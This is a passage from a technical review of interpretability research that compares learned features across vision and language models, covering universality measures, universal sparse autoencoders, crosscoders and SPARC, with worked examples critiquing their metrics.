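In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) traded fine detail for breadth, comparing 162 vision models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids. The models had been trained with labels, with captions or on images alone. The researchers gave every model the same 22,248 pictures of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories such as animals, foods and tools.

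For each model, the researchers took one vector xᵢ per image from the layer before the output and calculated how similar every pair of images was:

Sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

The result is a table, S, with one row and one column per image, whatever the size of the model's vectors. The product WWᵀ approximates S, where W has 50 columns and no negative values. Each column of W is a dimension that gives every image a weight. Images with high weights on the same dimension are similar according to the model.

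Unlike SAE features, these dimensions summarise similarities between whole images, so they have no location within an image and no direction in the token space, and nobody can ablate them the way Li ablated features. There are only 50 per model, so one dimension may combine what an SAE would divide among hundreds of features. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover features in superposition.

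To measure how widely a dimension recurs, they matched the 50 dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model and averaged the squared cosine over the 161 matches:

universality = (1/161) Σ cos²(w, w′)

Here w is the dimension's list of image weights, and w′ is the matching list from another model. Since non-negative lists always overlap somewhat, the scores are corrected for the agreement that remains after the images are shuffled.

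The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Independent factorizations of the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of that ceiling. The ranking was fairly robust, correlating at 0.81 with one based on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in cluttered scenes. Untrained networks scored near zero.

Crowdworkers then looked at the 64 highest-weighted images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the images shared an object or a meaning, sometimes with a similar appearance. The proportion with only a visual theme, such as colour or texture, hardly changed with universality. Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality also correlated at 0.63 with how consistently a dimension weighted images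 of the same category.

Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the similarity table became. The loss was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was. Dimensions peculiar to a model accounted for about as much of its similarities as widely shared ones.

Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted its average universality. Among models trained on ImageNet classification, the type of network made no significant difference, and neither did training on a larger version of ImageNet. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, but their evidence on the training objective is mixed. Across 23 networks with the same design and training images, the training task explained an estimated 60% of the variation in universality, and networks trained to recognize objects and scenes scored highest. Universality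 was low throughout this set, which may limit how far the result applies to general-purpose encoders.

The direct test of captions compared nine ViTs trained on the same images, some with CLIP's objective, some with SimCLR (which uses only images), and some with both. The CLIP models had lower universality than the others. The estimated effect was large, at 38% of the variation, but far from statistically significant. With only nine models, the test could easily have missed a real effect of captions.

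The universality of a model's dimensions correlated most strongly with how well the model predicted primate brain activity and human judgments. The correlation was 0.74 for activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects, and 0.76 for which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the other half and 0.33 for guessing. Further training on human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of nine models. These results suggest that the shared dimensions reflect something about the objects themselves. The choice of pictures also contributes, because a collection built from everyday object categories favours dimensions that separate those categories.

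The findings of Mahner and colleagues can be true alongside those of Stevens and colleagues, although they appear to conflict. Stevens and colleagues found meaning-based features in CLIP and none like them in DINOv2. Broad categories such as animals and food may emerge from almost any training on photographs, while a feature for Brazil may require captions. A summary of 50 dimensions would be too coarse to show the Brazil feature in any model.

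### How many unmatched features could be seed noise

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on CLIP and one on DINOv2 and finds a match for 30% of CLIP's features. Let q be the fraction of those features that DINOv2 also has, and s the chance that a DINOv2 SAE learns a feature the encoder has. If the matching makes no mistakes, then

matched = qs

unmatched because of the seed = q(1 − s)

With s = 0.5, the 30% match rate implies that DINOv2 has q = 60% of CLIP's features. Of the 70% without a match, 40 percentage points are then features that DINOv2 lacks, and 30 are features that it has but its SAE failed to learn. Without a measurement of s, the same result is compatible with any q from 30%, if the SAE learns every feature DINOv2 has, to 100%, if it learns only 30% of them.

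Dividing by an average s is only a rough correction, because some features are much easier to learn than others. If every Pythia feature in Paulo and Belrose's experiments had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from eight further runs, instead of the 35% they found. Training more SAEs on DINOv2 would therefore recover the easy features quickly but leave many of the hard ones unmatched, even if DINOv2 has them. The uncertainty is greatest for rare features, which may be where encoders mainly differ.

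Regression removes one source of this noise, since predicting a CLIP feature from DINOv2's activations requires no DINOv2 dictionary. But the CLIP feature may still come from a single training run. If another CLIP SAE would not have learned it, a failure to predict it could be due more to the particular SAE run than to a difference between the encoders. RSVC's same-model baseline does not detect this problem, because it predicts the concepts of the same factorization.

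The ceiling in Mahner and colleagues' study has a related limit. The median agreement between repeated factorizations was 0.84, so some dimensions may repeat poorly even within one model. If those dimensions are also the least universal, part of what appears specific to a model is noise from the factorization. This could help explain why people found no theme in most of the least universal dimensions.

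Retraining an SAE on the same copy of CLIP doesn't show which features CLIP would have learned from a different seed, so a feature found in CLIP but not in DINOv2 might come from CLIP's captions or from one particular training run. Mahner and colleagues' collection includes seven CLIP models of the same design trained on different image and caption datasets. Comparing SAE features among those seven, with several SAE seeds for each, would show how much CLIP models differ from one another, a useful baseline for comparing them with DINOv2.

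## One dictionary for several encoders: universal sparse autoencoders

Most of the comparisons so far match features between separately trained dictionaries, so differences between training runs can hide features that two encoders share. Thasarathan and colleagues avoid this by training one SAE on several encoders at once. Their universal SAE has a single list of features, so feature 500, for example, is supposed to be the same feature in every encoder. This removes the need for matching, but as Li notes, a shared code aligns the encoders' features by construction, so some of the agreement may come from the training method.

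### A shared code with separate decoders

Because the encoders' tokens lie in different spaces, a universal SAE has a separate encoding map and a separate decoder for each vision encoder, and only the list of features is common to all. If xᵢ is the token that encoder i produces for a patch, the code and the reconstructions are

z = TopK( Eᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) )

x̂ⱼ = Dⱼz, for every encoder j

A feature for stripes, say, has one coefficient in z but a different direction in each decoder.

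Each training step begins by picking one encoder at random. If it picks SigLIP, the program computes codes from SigLIP's tokens for a batch of images. It then decodes these codes with every decoder, to reconstruct what SigLIP and each of the other encoders produced for the same patches. The loss adds up all the errors:

L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼz‖

Finally, the program updates SigLIP's encoding map and decoder. The other encoders' maps and decoders stay fixed until their turn, and the vision encoders themselves never change. Thasarathan and colleagues chose this scheme as a compromise, because computing codes from every encoder at each step would take too much memory and computation, and training on one random pair at a time converged slowly.

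Under this rule, the pressure to share features acts only on the encoding maps. SigLIP's decoder affects only the error for SigLIP's own tokens. If the program discards gradients left over from earlier steps, each decoder learns only from codes computed on its own encoder. But SigLIP's encoding map affects all the errors, so it has to learn codes that the other decoders can use without adapting to them.

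Because only k features can be active per token, the summed loss favours features that lower the error for several encoders. Suppose one feature would lower DINOv2's error by 3 and leave two other encoders' errors unchanged, while another would lower all three errors by 2. Training a separate SAE for DINOv2 would favour the first feature, but training a universal SAE would favour the second, which lowers the total error by 6. Features that only one encoder has are at a further disadvantage if the other decoders never learned a useful direction for them, because activating such a feature then adds an arbitrary vector to the other reconstructions.

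However, the loss measures how accurate the reconstructions are, whichever features produce them, and never directly compares the codes of two encoders. Later methods such as *SPARC* place stricter requirements on the shared code.

### DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE with 6,144 features on patch tokens from the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. They trained it on ImageNet's training images and evaluated it on the validation images. To stop encoders with larger activations from dominating the loss, they standardized each encoder's tokens using the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 random samples. They also replaced the usual squared error with the sum of absolute errors, which improved training and made the features easier to interpret. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

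Thasarathan and colleagues chose the final layer because earlier work had found that it gives better features and more accurate estimates of their importance. But the patch tokens in this layer have different roles in the three encoders. DINOv2's patch loss trains them directly. The ViT's classifier uses only the class token, so its predictions don't depend on the final patch tokens. Comparing earlier layers might therefore give different results for the ViT. The researchers list the restriction to one layer as a limitation, along with some sensitivity to training settings as the number of encoders grows.

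Many of the features are easy to recognise. The 100 most important include features for yellow, blue, the background behind a bird, thin wiry objects, bolts, and the open jaws of animals. Some are spatially precise. The blue feature picks out the blue caps in a checkerboard of bottle caps, and a feature for dog faces leaves out the eyes. Other features respond to shells, wood, auditoriums, and places where an object touches the ground. In the published examples, the heatmaps of all three encoders highlight the same kinds of image region. A small share of the features have no clear meaning.

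### Reconstructing one encoder from another

When the code comes from the same encoder as the tokens, the universal SAE reconstructs them fairly well. These are its R² scores on ImageNet and on two collections that it did not train on:

| Images | SigLIP | DINOv2 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| CelebA (faces of celebrities) | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

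Using one shared dictionary instead of separate SAEs raises the unexplained variance from roughly 30% to 40% for SigLIP and the ViT, but changes little for DINOv2. The features also transfer to new images to some extent. One feature responds to animal jaws in ImageNet and human jaws in CelebA, and a checkerboard feature responds to both tiles and crossword puzzles.

Translation, which reconstructs one encoder's tokens from another's code, is less accurate. Thasarathan and colleagues report R² scores of 0.31 and 0.36 for the two directions between SigLIP and DINOv2, 0.25 and 0.30 between SigLIP and the ViT, and 0.31 and 0.45 between DINOv2 and the ViT. A positive score means a code computed on one encoder contains information about the other's tokens. The scores probably understate how much information the encoders share, because the code has only k active features and already loses a good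 part of the information in the tokens it comes from.

Two encoders may use different features even when R² is positive. Dhimoila and colleagues explain how a universal SAE could translate well without shared features. Suppose that, early in training, DINOv2's map starts using feature 10 for dog faces and SigLIP's map starts using feature 20. If every decoder has a direction for dog faces at both positions, either code will reconstruct every encoder's representation of dog faces. Translation could be perfect even though no feature is active for both encoders. The limit on active features does not prevent this, because it applies to each encoder's code separately.

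The update rule makes this outcome less likely, since SigLIP's decoder would learn a direction for feature 10 only if SigLIP's own code used that feature. But splitting the dog-face feature in two would give the same loss as sharing a single feature, and in a later test by Dhimoila and colleagues, universal SAEs scored much higher on translation than on concept consistency. R² also doesn't show how many features are responsible for the score. A few common ones, such as features separating objects from their background, might account for much of a score of 0.3.

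### Firing entropy

To find out whether the encoders use the same features, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each one fires, meaning that its coefficient exceeds a small threshold. Let pᵢ be the share of a feature's firings that come from encoder i. With M encoders, its firing entropy is

FE = −(1 / ln M) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The score is 1 if the feature fires equally often for every encoder and 0 if it fires for only one. If it fires equally often for two of three encoders and never for the third, the score is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. Here are some other cases, with invented counts:

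| Firings in the three encoders | Firing entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 100, 100, 100 | 1.00 |
| 100, 100, 0 | 0.63 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 0.58 |
| 90, 10, 0 | 0.30 |
| 95, 5, 0 | 0.18 |

The distribution of scores had two peaks, one at 1, with over 1,000 of the 6,144 features, and one near 0.6. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the lower peak as features that favour two encoders, which is plausible because a feature that fires equally in two encoders and never in the third scores 0.63. But a feature with 80% of its firings in one encoder and 10% in each of the others scores 0.58, so the peak could also contain features that mostly belong to one encoder. Publishing the three shares for each feature would show which kinds the peak contains.

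Few features scored below 0.2, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as a sign that most are shared. But a feature scores that low only if about 95% of its firings come from a single encoder. The summed loss also discourages such features, so a universal SAE might learn few of them even if an encoder had thousands that the others lack. On the texture images, the distribution had a third peak, for features that fire in only one encoder.

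High entropy is weak evidence of sharing, because it doesn't depend on which patches a feature fires on. If feature 500 fires on 100 patches of sky in DINOv2, 100 patches of grass in SigLIP and 100 patches of fur in the ViT, its entropy is exactly 1, even though the same position in the code represents three unrelated things.

### Co-firing on the same patch

Co-firing addresses this problem. A feature co-fires on a patch if it fires there for all three encoders. For each encoder, Thasarathan and colleagues divide the number of these patches by the number on which the feature fires for that encoder:

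co-firing proportion = (patches where it fires for all three) / (patches where it fires for encoder i)

For the 1,000 features with the highest energy in each encoder, this proportion averaged 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the ViT, or 0.312 overall. Only the top 100 to 200 features co-fired on more than half of the patches where they fired.

An average of 0.31 is far above chance for features that fire rarely. If a feature fires on 2% of patches in each of the three encoders, and the encoders fire independently, then when it fires in one encoder it will also fire in both of the others only 0.04% of the time. For a feature that fires on half of all patches, the figure would be 25%. Thasarathan and colleagues don't give a chance level for each feature, so the proportions for the most common features are hard to judge.

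Requiring all three encoders to fire also makes the measure strict. If each of the other two encoders independently fired on 56% of the patches where the first one does, the co-firing proportion would be 0.31. Agreement between pairs of encoders could therefore be considerably higher than the reported averages. Even copies of the same encoder would probably score below 1, since SAEs trained with different seeds differ in which features are active. One could measure this ceiling by training a universal SAE on copies of one encoder, with different starting weights for each copy's encoding map and decoder.

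Thasarathan and colleagues infer from DINOv2's lower average that SigLIP and the ViT share more features with each other. The measure can't support this, because the numerator for each feature counts only the patches where it fires in all three encoders, and so is the same for each encoder. Suppose a feature fires on 130 patches in DINOv2, 100 in SigLIP and 100 in the ViT, and that 35 of these patches are common to all three. Its co-firing proportions are 0.27, 0.35 and 0.35, close to the published averages. DINOv2's is lower only because the feature fires more often there. SigLIP and the ViT could agree on just those 35 patches or on all 100, and the proportions would be the same. The published averages are a little more complicated, since the 1,000 top features may differ between encoders, but they don't measure agreement between pairs either.

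The translation scores do compare pairs, and they suggest the opposite. SigLIP and the ViT have the lowest scores of the three pairs. DINOv2's tokens are easier to reconstruct, which could raise the scores of its pairs, but SigLIP and the ViT still score lowest after each score is divided by the target encoder's own R². Their average is then about 0.46, compared with 0.49 for SigLIP and DINOv2 and at least 0.55 for DINOv2 and the ViT. This isn't conclusive either, because translation doesn't require the encoders to use the same features. Counting co-fires separately for each pair would be a better test.

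### Are the most important features the most widely shared?

Thasarathan and colleagues also conclude that the most important features are highly universal. They measure importance by energy, which they define as the squared length of a feature's average contribution to the reconstruction:

energy = ‖ mean(z) d ‖²

Here z is the feature's coefficient and d is its direction. The correlation between energy and the number of co-fires was 0.63 across all features and 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-fires.

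Both quantities grow with how often a feature fires, which could produce a high correlation by itself. The mean coefficient is equal to fa, where f is the share of patches on which the feature fires and a is its average coefficient on those patches. If d has length one, the energy is f²a². The number of co-fires is the co-firing proportion times the number of firings, so it also rises with f. Take three invented features that are equally strong when active and that all co-fire on exactly 30% of their firings:

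| Firings | Co-fires | Relative energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

The correlation between co-fires and energy is 0.997, even though no feature is more widely shared than another. Keeping only features with at least 1,000 co-fires does not remove this correlation. ImageNet's validation images contain almost 10 million patches, so the frequencies of the remaining features can still differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

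A fairer test would correlate the co-firing proportion with a, the feature's strength when it is active, or compare features that fire about equally often. The published proportions do show that high energy doesn't guarantee wide sharing, since most of the 1,000 highest-energy features co-fire on fewer than half of their firings. Mahner and colleagues, using different measures, found almost no relation between importance and universality. Important features may still be shared more often than others, but a correlation with the raw number of co-fires can't establish this.

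### Features that separate dictionaries lack

A joint dictionary might contain features that SAEs trained on one encoder miss. To look for them, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each encoder and matched its features one-to-one with those of the universal SAE by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The mean cosines for all features come from the area under a curve that shows the share of matches with a cosine above each threshold. This area equals the mean if no cosine is negative.

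| Encoder | Matches with a cosine above 0.5 | Mean cosine, all features | Mean cosine, 1,000 features that co-fire most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Matches with random vectors had a mean cosine of 0.13. Thasarathan and colleagues take the low overlap to mean that joint training finds shared features that may not emerge in separate training, but they did not measure how much of the gap comes from the seed alone.

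Other studies suggest that different random seeds alone don't explain such a low overlap. For TopK SAEs trained separately on DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.54 between seeds with 2,000 features. Choi and colleagues found values between 0.73 and 0.78 with 6,144 features, the same number as in the universal SAE. The 0.36 between the joint and separate dictionaries is well below both. For SigLIP too, only 23% of the joint features had a match above 0.5, whereas about half of Li's pairs from separate SigLIP dictionaries of the same size had cosines above 0.7 for both decoder directions and encoder rows. These studies used different training recipes, and Li used an earlier layer, so the comparison is approximate.

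Dividing DINOv2's overlap of 26% by the chance that a separate SAE finds a learnable feature gives a rough estimate of the share of joint features that separate SAEs could learn. If that chance is 50%, in line with Fel and colleagues' figure, the share is about 52%. If it is 80%, as Choi and colleagues' higher cosines might suggest, the share is about a third. The rest, roughly half to two-thirds of the joint features, would be specific to joint training.

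But these remaining directions may not be new features. The universal SAE has 6,144 directions for each encoder, including directions for features that never fire in that encoder. If each decoder learns only from its own encoder's codes, those directions stay close to their random starting values and can match a separate dictionary only by chance. The universal SAE also reconstructs SigLIP and the ViT less accurately than separate SAEs do, so some of its directions may be poorer versions of ones the separate SAEs learned. Excluding directions that rarely fire would show how much of the gap comes from unused ones.

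Overlap with separately trained dictionaries is higher for the features that co-fire most, especially in DINOv2, where the mean cosine rises from 0.36 across all features to 0.65. This fits the idea that separate training already finds the most widely shared features. It could also be another effect of frequency, since features that co-fire often are common, and common features tend to repeat better between seeds. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the ViT has the highest overlap across all features because its design and training are simpler, but that explanation would also have to account for DINOv2 overtaking the ViT among the features that co-fire most.

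To show that joint training finds something new, researchers could train perhaps ten separate SAEs per encoder with the same recipe and look for features of the universal SAE that appear in none of them. They would also need to train several universal SAEs with different seeds, because a feature that appears in only one run, joint or separate, may be an accident of the seed.

### Features that fire for one encoder

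Some features fire almost entirely for one encoder. Thasarathan and colleagues found that many of the features specific to DINOv2 concern the three-dimensional layout of a scene. Two respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and two to scenes viewed at an angle, one from the left and one from the right. Others respond to groups of objects at different distances, ground that slopes uphill in the background, the top faces and corners of box-shaped objects, and the rims of domes.

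The features specific to SigLIP tend to respond to both pictures and writing. One responds to star shapes and to the word "star", even when only some of its letters are visible. Another responds to musical instruments and written notes, and a third to the letter C.

Thasarathan and colleagues relate these differences to how the encoders were trained. DINOv2 was trained on different crops and hidden patches, which could reward information about geometry. SigLIP learned from captions, so its training could reward treating a printed word as equivalent to the thing it names. The meaning-based features that Stevens and colleagues found in CLIP fit this account. The explanations are plausible, but Thasarathan and colleagues proposed them after seeing the features and did not test them. They show selected examples without reporting what share of the features specific to each encoder fit the pattern.

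A feature that fires for only one encoder may also have a counterpart elsewhere in the dictionary. In the dog-face example, feature 10 would fire only for DINOv2 and feature 20 only for SigLIP. Both would have a firing entropy of zero and look specific to one encoder, even though they both respond to dog faces. SigLIP might also spread information about perspective over several features that respond to roads, corridors and railway tracks.

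Two checks would help rule this out. The first is to correlate the coefficients of DINOv2's perspective features with those of every feature in SigLIP's code, which would reveal a counterpart at another position. The second is to predict the same coefficients from SigLIP's full tokens, as RSVC does, which would detect perspective information even if no single feature held it. If both checks found nothing, there would be good reason to think SigLIP doesn't represent perspective the way DINOv2 does, at least in its final layer.

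### Images that activate the same feature

Because the universal SAE gives a feature the same position in every encoder's code, a researcher can ask each encoder for an image that strongly activates it. Thasarathan and colleagues call this coordinated activation maximization. For feature k and encoder i, it looks for the image x that maximises

zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x)

where zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the feature's coefficient and R(x) penalises unnatural images. Without such a restriction, this kind of search often ends in noise that activates the feature but means nothing to a person. The researchers used a method called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. It keeps the strength of each wave fixed and changes only their positions, which is enough to create shapes and textures.

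The program runs a separate search for each encoder, and a person then compares the images. For many features, the images looked alike. All three encoders produced recognisable images for curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. SigLIP's images for the star, music and letter features contained both the objects and printed text.

The features also differed between encoders. For simple features such as curves, DINOv2's images contained much larger patterns than those of the other encoders, and on real photographs its curve feature responded more strongly, particularly to large curves. For a brown grass feature, the heatmaps highlighted grass, but some encoders' images included birds, so in those encoders the feature may respond partly to animals that often appear on grass.

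These images are useful for forming hypotheses about a feature, but they are weak evidence that encoders share it. The three searches have only the feature's position in the code in common, and a person has to judge whether the results look similar enough. The images also depend on the restrictions that keep them looking natural. A stricter test would show each encoder the images made for the others. If the image that maximises the curve feature for DINOv2 also activates it strongly for SigLIP and the ViT, and images made for other features do not, the encoders' agreement extends beyond the photographs in ImageNet. For the grass feature, the same test could show whether a bird on its own activates it in every encoder or only in some.

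## Forcing encoders to use the same features

A universal SAE computes each code from one encoder at a time, so it can learn one feature for dog faces in DINOv2 and a different one for dog faces in SigLIP. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this, most of which tie the encoders' codes together during training. Some of the agreement they report between encoders therefore comes from the method, and it is hard to work out how much.

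### Crosscoders add the encoders' contributions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They designed it for language models, but the same equations work for two vision encoders. If x₁ and x₂ are the two encoders' tokens for the same patch, the crosscoder computes a single code from both:

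z = max(0, E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁ and x̂₂ = D₂z + b₂

Each feature has a direction d in the first decoder and a direction d′ in the second. The loss is

L = ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ( ‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖ )

Because there is only one code, the two encoders can't disagree about which features are active. They can differ in how much each feature contributes to their reconstructions, which researchers measure with the relative decoder norm:

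r = ‖d‖ / ( ‖d‖ + ‖d′‖ )

A feature with r near 1 belongs to the first encoder, one with r near 0 belongs to the second, and one with r near 0.5 counts as shared.

Exclusive features are possible because the penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two decoder directions. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 in one decoder and a useless one of length 0.1 in the other. The useless direction raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, so the penalty pushes training to shrink it to zero. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(1² + 0.1²), the useless direction would add only about 0.005.

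Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The relative norms formed three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and almost all the rest were shared.

A feature could be labelled shared even if the two encoders represent different things, because the label means only that one coefficient helps to reconstruct both encoders' tokens. If boats always appear with water, for example, one feature could have a boat direction in the first decoder and a water direction in the second, and still have a relative norm of exactly 0.5. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that the crosscoder makes only the summed code sparse and interpretable, not each encoder's contribution to it. They later tested those contributions separately.

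### Why the loss favours shared features

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why crosscoders find so many shared features. The sparsity penalty counts a shared feature twice, once for each direction, but the feature also reduces two reconstruction errors. If a feature lowers one model's error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty, the net gain is 3. A feature that does this for both models has a net gain of 6. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will keep the shared one.

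An exclusive feature can compete only by explaining more, for example by responding to several unrelated things. In the language models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. They reproduced this with artificial data. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when the data contained 700 true features and the crosscoder had room for 1,024. The two kinds were active about equally often when the data contained only 450 and the crosscoder had room for 4,096.

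TopK versions have an even stronger bias because a shared feature takes up only one of the k places for active features, as in a universal SAE.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared two language models with different architectures, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and found almost no features strictly exclusive to either. A relative norm of 1 would mean a feature was exclusive to Llama, and 0 would mean it was exclusive to Qwen. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had a mean of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen had a mean of 0.17. The researchers then reserved a small part of the dictionary for each model and cut those features off from the other model. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features but also produced more false ones. On the real models, most of the reserved features did not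 match any meaningful difference in behaviour.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) found a related problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, which compares two small language models trained from scratch. Many features labelled as shared had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. The researchers conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. They may be right, but the difference in direction is weak evidence, because separately trained networks can represent the same thing in different directions.

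### How SPARC selects features for all encoders at once

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2026) took a different approach in *SPARC*, which gives each encoder its own coefficients but selects the active features jointly. For each image, every encoder s first gets a score for every feature:

hₛ = Eₛ(xₛ − bₛ) + cₛ

The program adds each feature's scores across encoders and keeps the k features with the highest totals. For those features, each encoder's coefficient is its own score, or zero if that score is negative. All other coefficients are zero.

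Here is an invented example with two encoders, four features and k = 2:

| Feature | DINOv2 score | CLIP score | Total | DINOv2 coefficient | CLIP coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

With separate selection, DINOv2 would have used features 1 and 2, and CLIP features 2 and 4. Joint selection keeps features 2 and 4 for both. DINOv2 loses feature 1, its highest-scoring feature, and feature 4 stays inactive because its DINOv2 score is negative. The active features can therefore still differ between encoders on a given image, although *SPARC* describes them as identical.

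The second part of the method is an extra loss. Each code has to reconstruct its own encoder's vector and also those of all the other encoders:

L = Σₛ err(xₛ, Dₛzₛ) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ err(xₜ, Dₜzₛ)

Here err is a normalised squared error, and λ is 1 in the full method. In the example, CLIP's decoder must reconstruct CLIP's vector from DINOv2's code, which lacks feature 4. The error would fall if DINOv2's encoding map learned to give feature 4 a positive score on such images. If nothing in DINOv2's vectors predicts feature 4, the error stays high, which pushes training to replace feature 4 with a feature that both encoders' vectors predict.

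### Results on DINOv2 and CLIP

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on 1.7 million captioned photographs from the Open Images collection. It had 8,192 features and selected 64 of them per image. They used DINOv2, CLIP's vision encoder and CLIP's text encoder, with one vector for each whole image or caption, so the results don't cover individual patches. All runs used the same seed.

To test whether a feature means the same thing in two encoders, they took the 50 images with the highest coefficients in each encoder and counted the labels that Open Images gives them. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the overlap is the generalised Jaccard similarity:

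J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

For example, if one encoder's 50 images show 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other's show 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20), or 0.67. These are the averages over all features and pairs of encoders, together with the share of features that are ever active in each encoder:

| Method | Mean overlap | Active in all three | Active in only one or two |
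| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPARC | 0.80 | 84% | 0% |
| SPARC without the second loss | 0.73 | 98% | 0.2% |
| Separate selection, with the second loss | 0.26 | 44% | 56% |
| Separate selection, without the second loss | 0.17 | 86% | 14% |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 | 45% | 51% |

In the full method, the remaining 16% of features are dead, meaning they are never active in any encoder. The 0.80 is an average over all 8,192 features. The live features average about 0.95 if the dead ones count as zero, and about 0.77 if the dead ones count as perfect matches.

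The fourth row shows that being active in every encoder is a poor sign of sharing. In that version, 86% of the features were active in all three encoders, but their labels hardly overlapped.

Joint selection also affects reconstruction. The first three rows of this table give the R² for reconstructing each encoder's vectors from its own code, and the last row gives the average R² for reconstructing them from another encoder's code. Both SPARC versions shown include the second loss.

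| Vectors | SPARC | Separate selection | Universal SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP images | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| CLIP text | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Average from another encoder's code | 0.51 | −0.59 | 0.29 |

Joint selection makes CLIP's reconstructions clearly worse, raising the unexplained variance from 27% to 34% for images and from 13% to 28% for text. DINOv2 can be reconstructed usably with joint selection but hardly at all with separate selection. The average R² under separate selection is negative mainly because reconstructing DINOv2 from CLIP text had an R² of −4.5, far worse than always guessing the mean.

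### How much of the 0.80 is built in

SPARC selects features jointly during both training and evaluation. A feature can be active for DINOv2 on a test image only if SPARC selected it using the combined scores of DINOv2, CLIP and the caption. For each feature, the top 50 images for both vision encoders therefore come from the same pool. With 64 features selected per image and about 113,000 test images, the average pool has around 900 images.

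If CLIP's scores dominate the total, a feature's pool could consist mostly of cat images. DINOv2's 50 highest coefficients would then also fall mostly on cats, so the overlap could be high even if DINOv2's coefficients were random within the pool. A simple control would be to shuffle each encoder's coefficients within the pool and measure the overlap again. Only the amount by which the 0.80 overlap exceeds this baseline would be evidence that the encoders agree.

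The ablations suggest that joint selection matters. On its own, it raises the overlap from 0.17 to 0.73, while the second loss alone raises it only to 0.26.

A retrieval test gives nearly the opposite result. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the CLIP code of each image and looked for the most similar DINOv2 code in the test set. The best match came from the same image 35% of the time with the full method, 37% with separate selection and the second loss, and 8% with joint selection alone. In models trained on the smaller COCO collection, the figures were 76%, 69% and 26%. On this test, most of the accuracy comes from the second loss, and joint selection adds little or nothing. Retrieval compares whole codes rather than single features, so these results don't refute the 0.80, but a method can evidently score 0.73 on label overlap while its codes for the same image are often not very similar.

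The comparison with the universal SAE is also less informative than the gap between 0.80 and 0.22 suggests. The universal SAE explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors in this test, whereas Thasarathan and colleagues reported 77% for DINOv2's patch tokens in their own. A dictionary that reconstructs DINOv2's vectors this poorly can't be expected to match DINOv2's features with CLIP's. Thasarathan and colleagues used standardisation, which *SPARC* doesn't mention for its baseline, and leaving it out might explain part of the poor fit. The version with separate selection also fits DINOv2 poorly, with an R² of 0.07.

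The fairest test would be to train SPARC as usual and then select each encoder's features using only that encoder's scores. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for language models, testing SPARC, universal SAEs and its own method with both joint and separate selection. Its method had higher agreement than the other two on every measure. It also reconstructed three of the four models better with separate selection than with joint selection, so a dictionary trained with joint selection doesn't necessarily depend on it afterwards.

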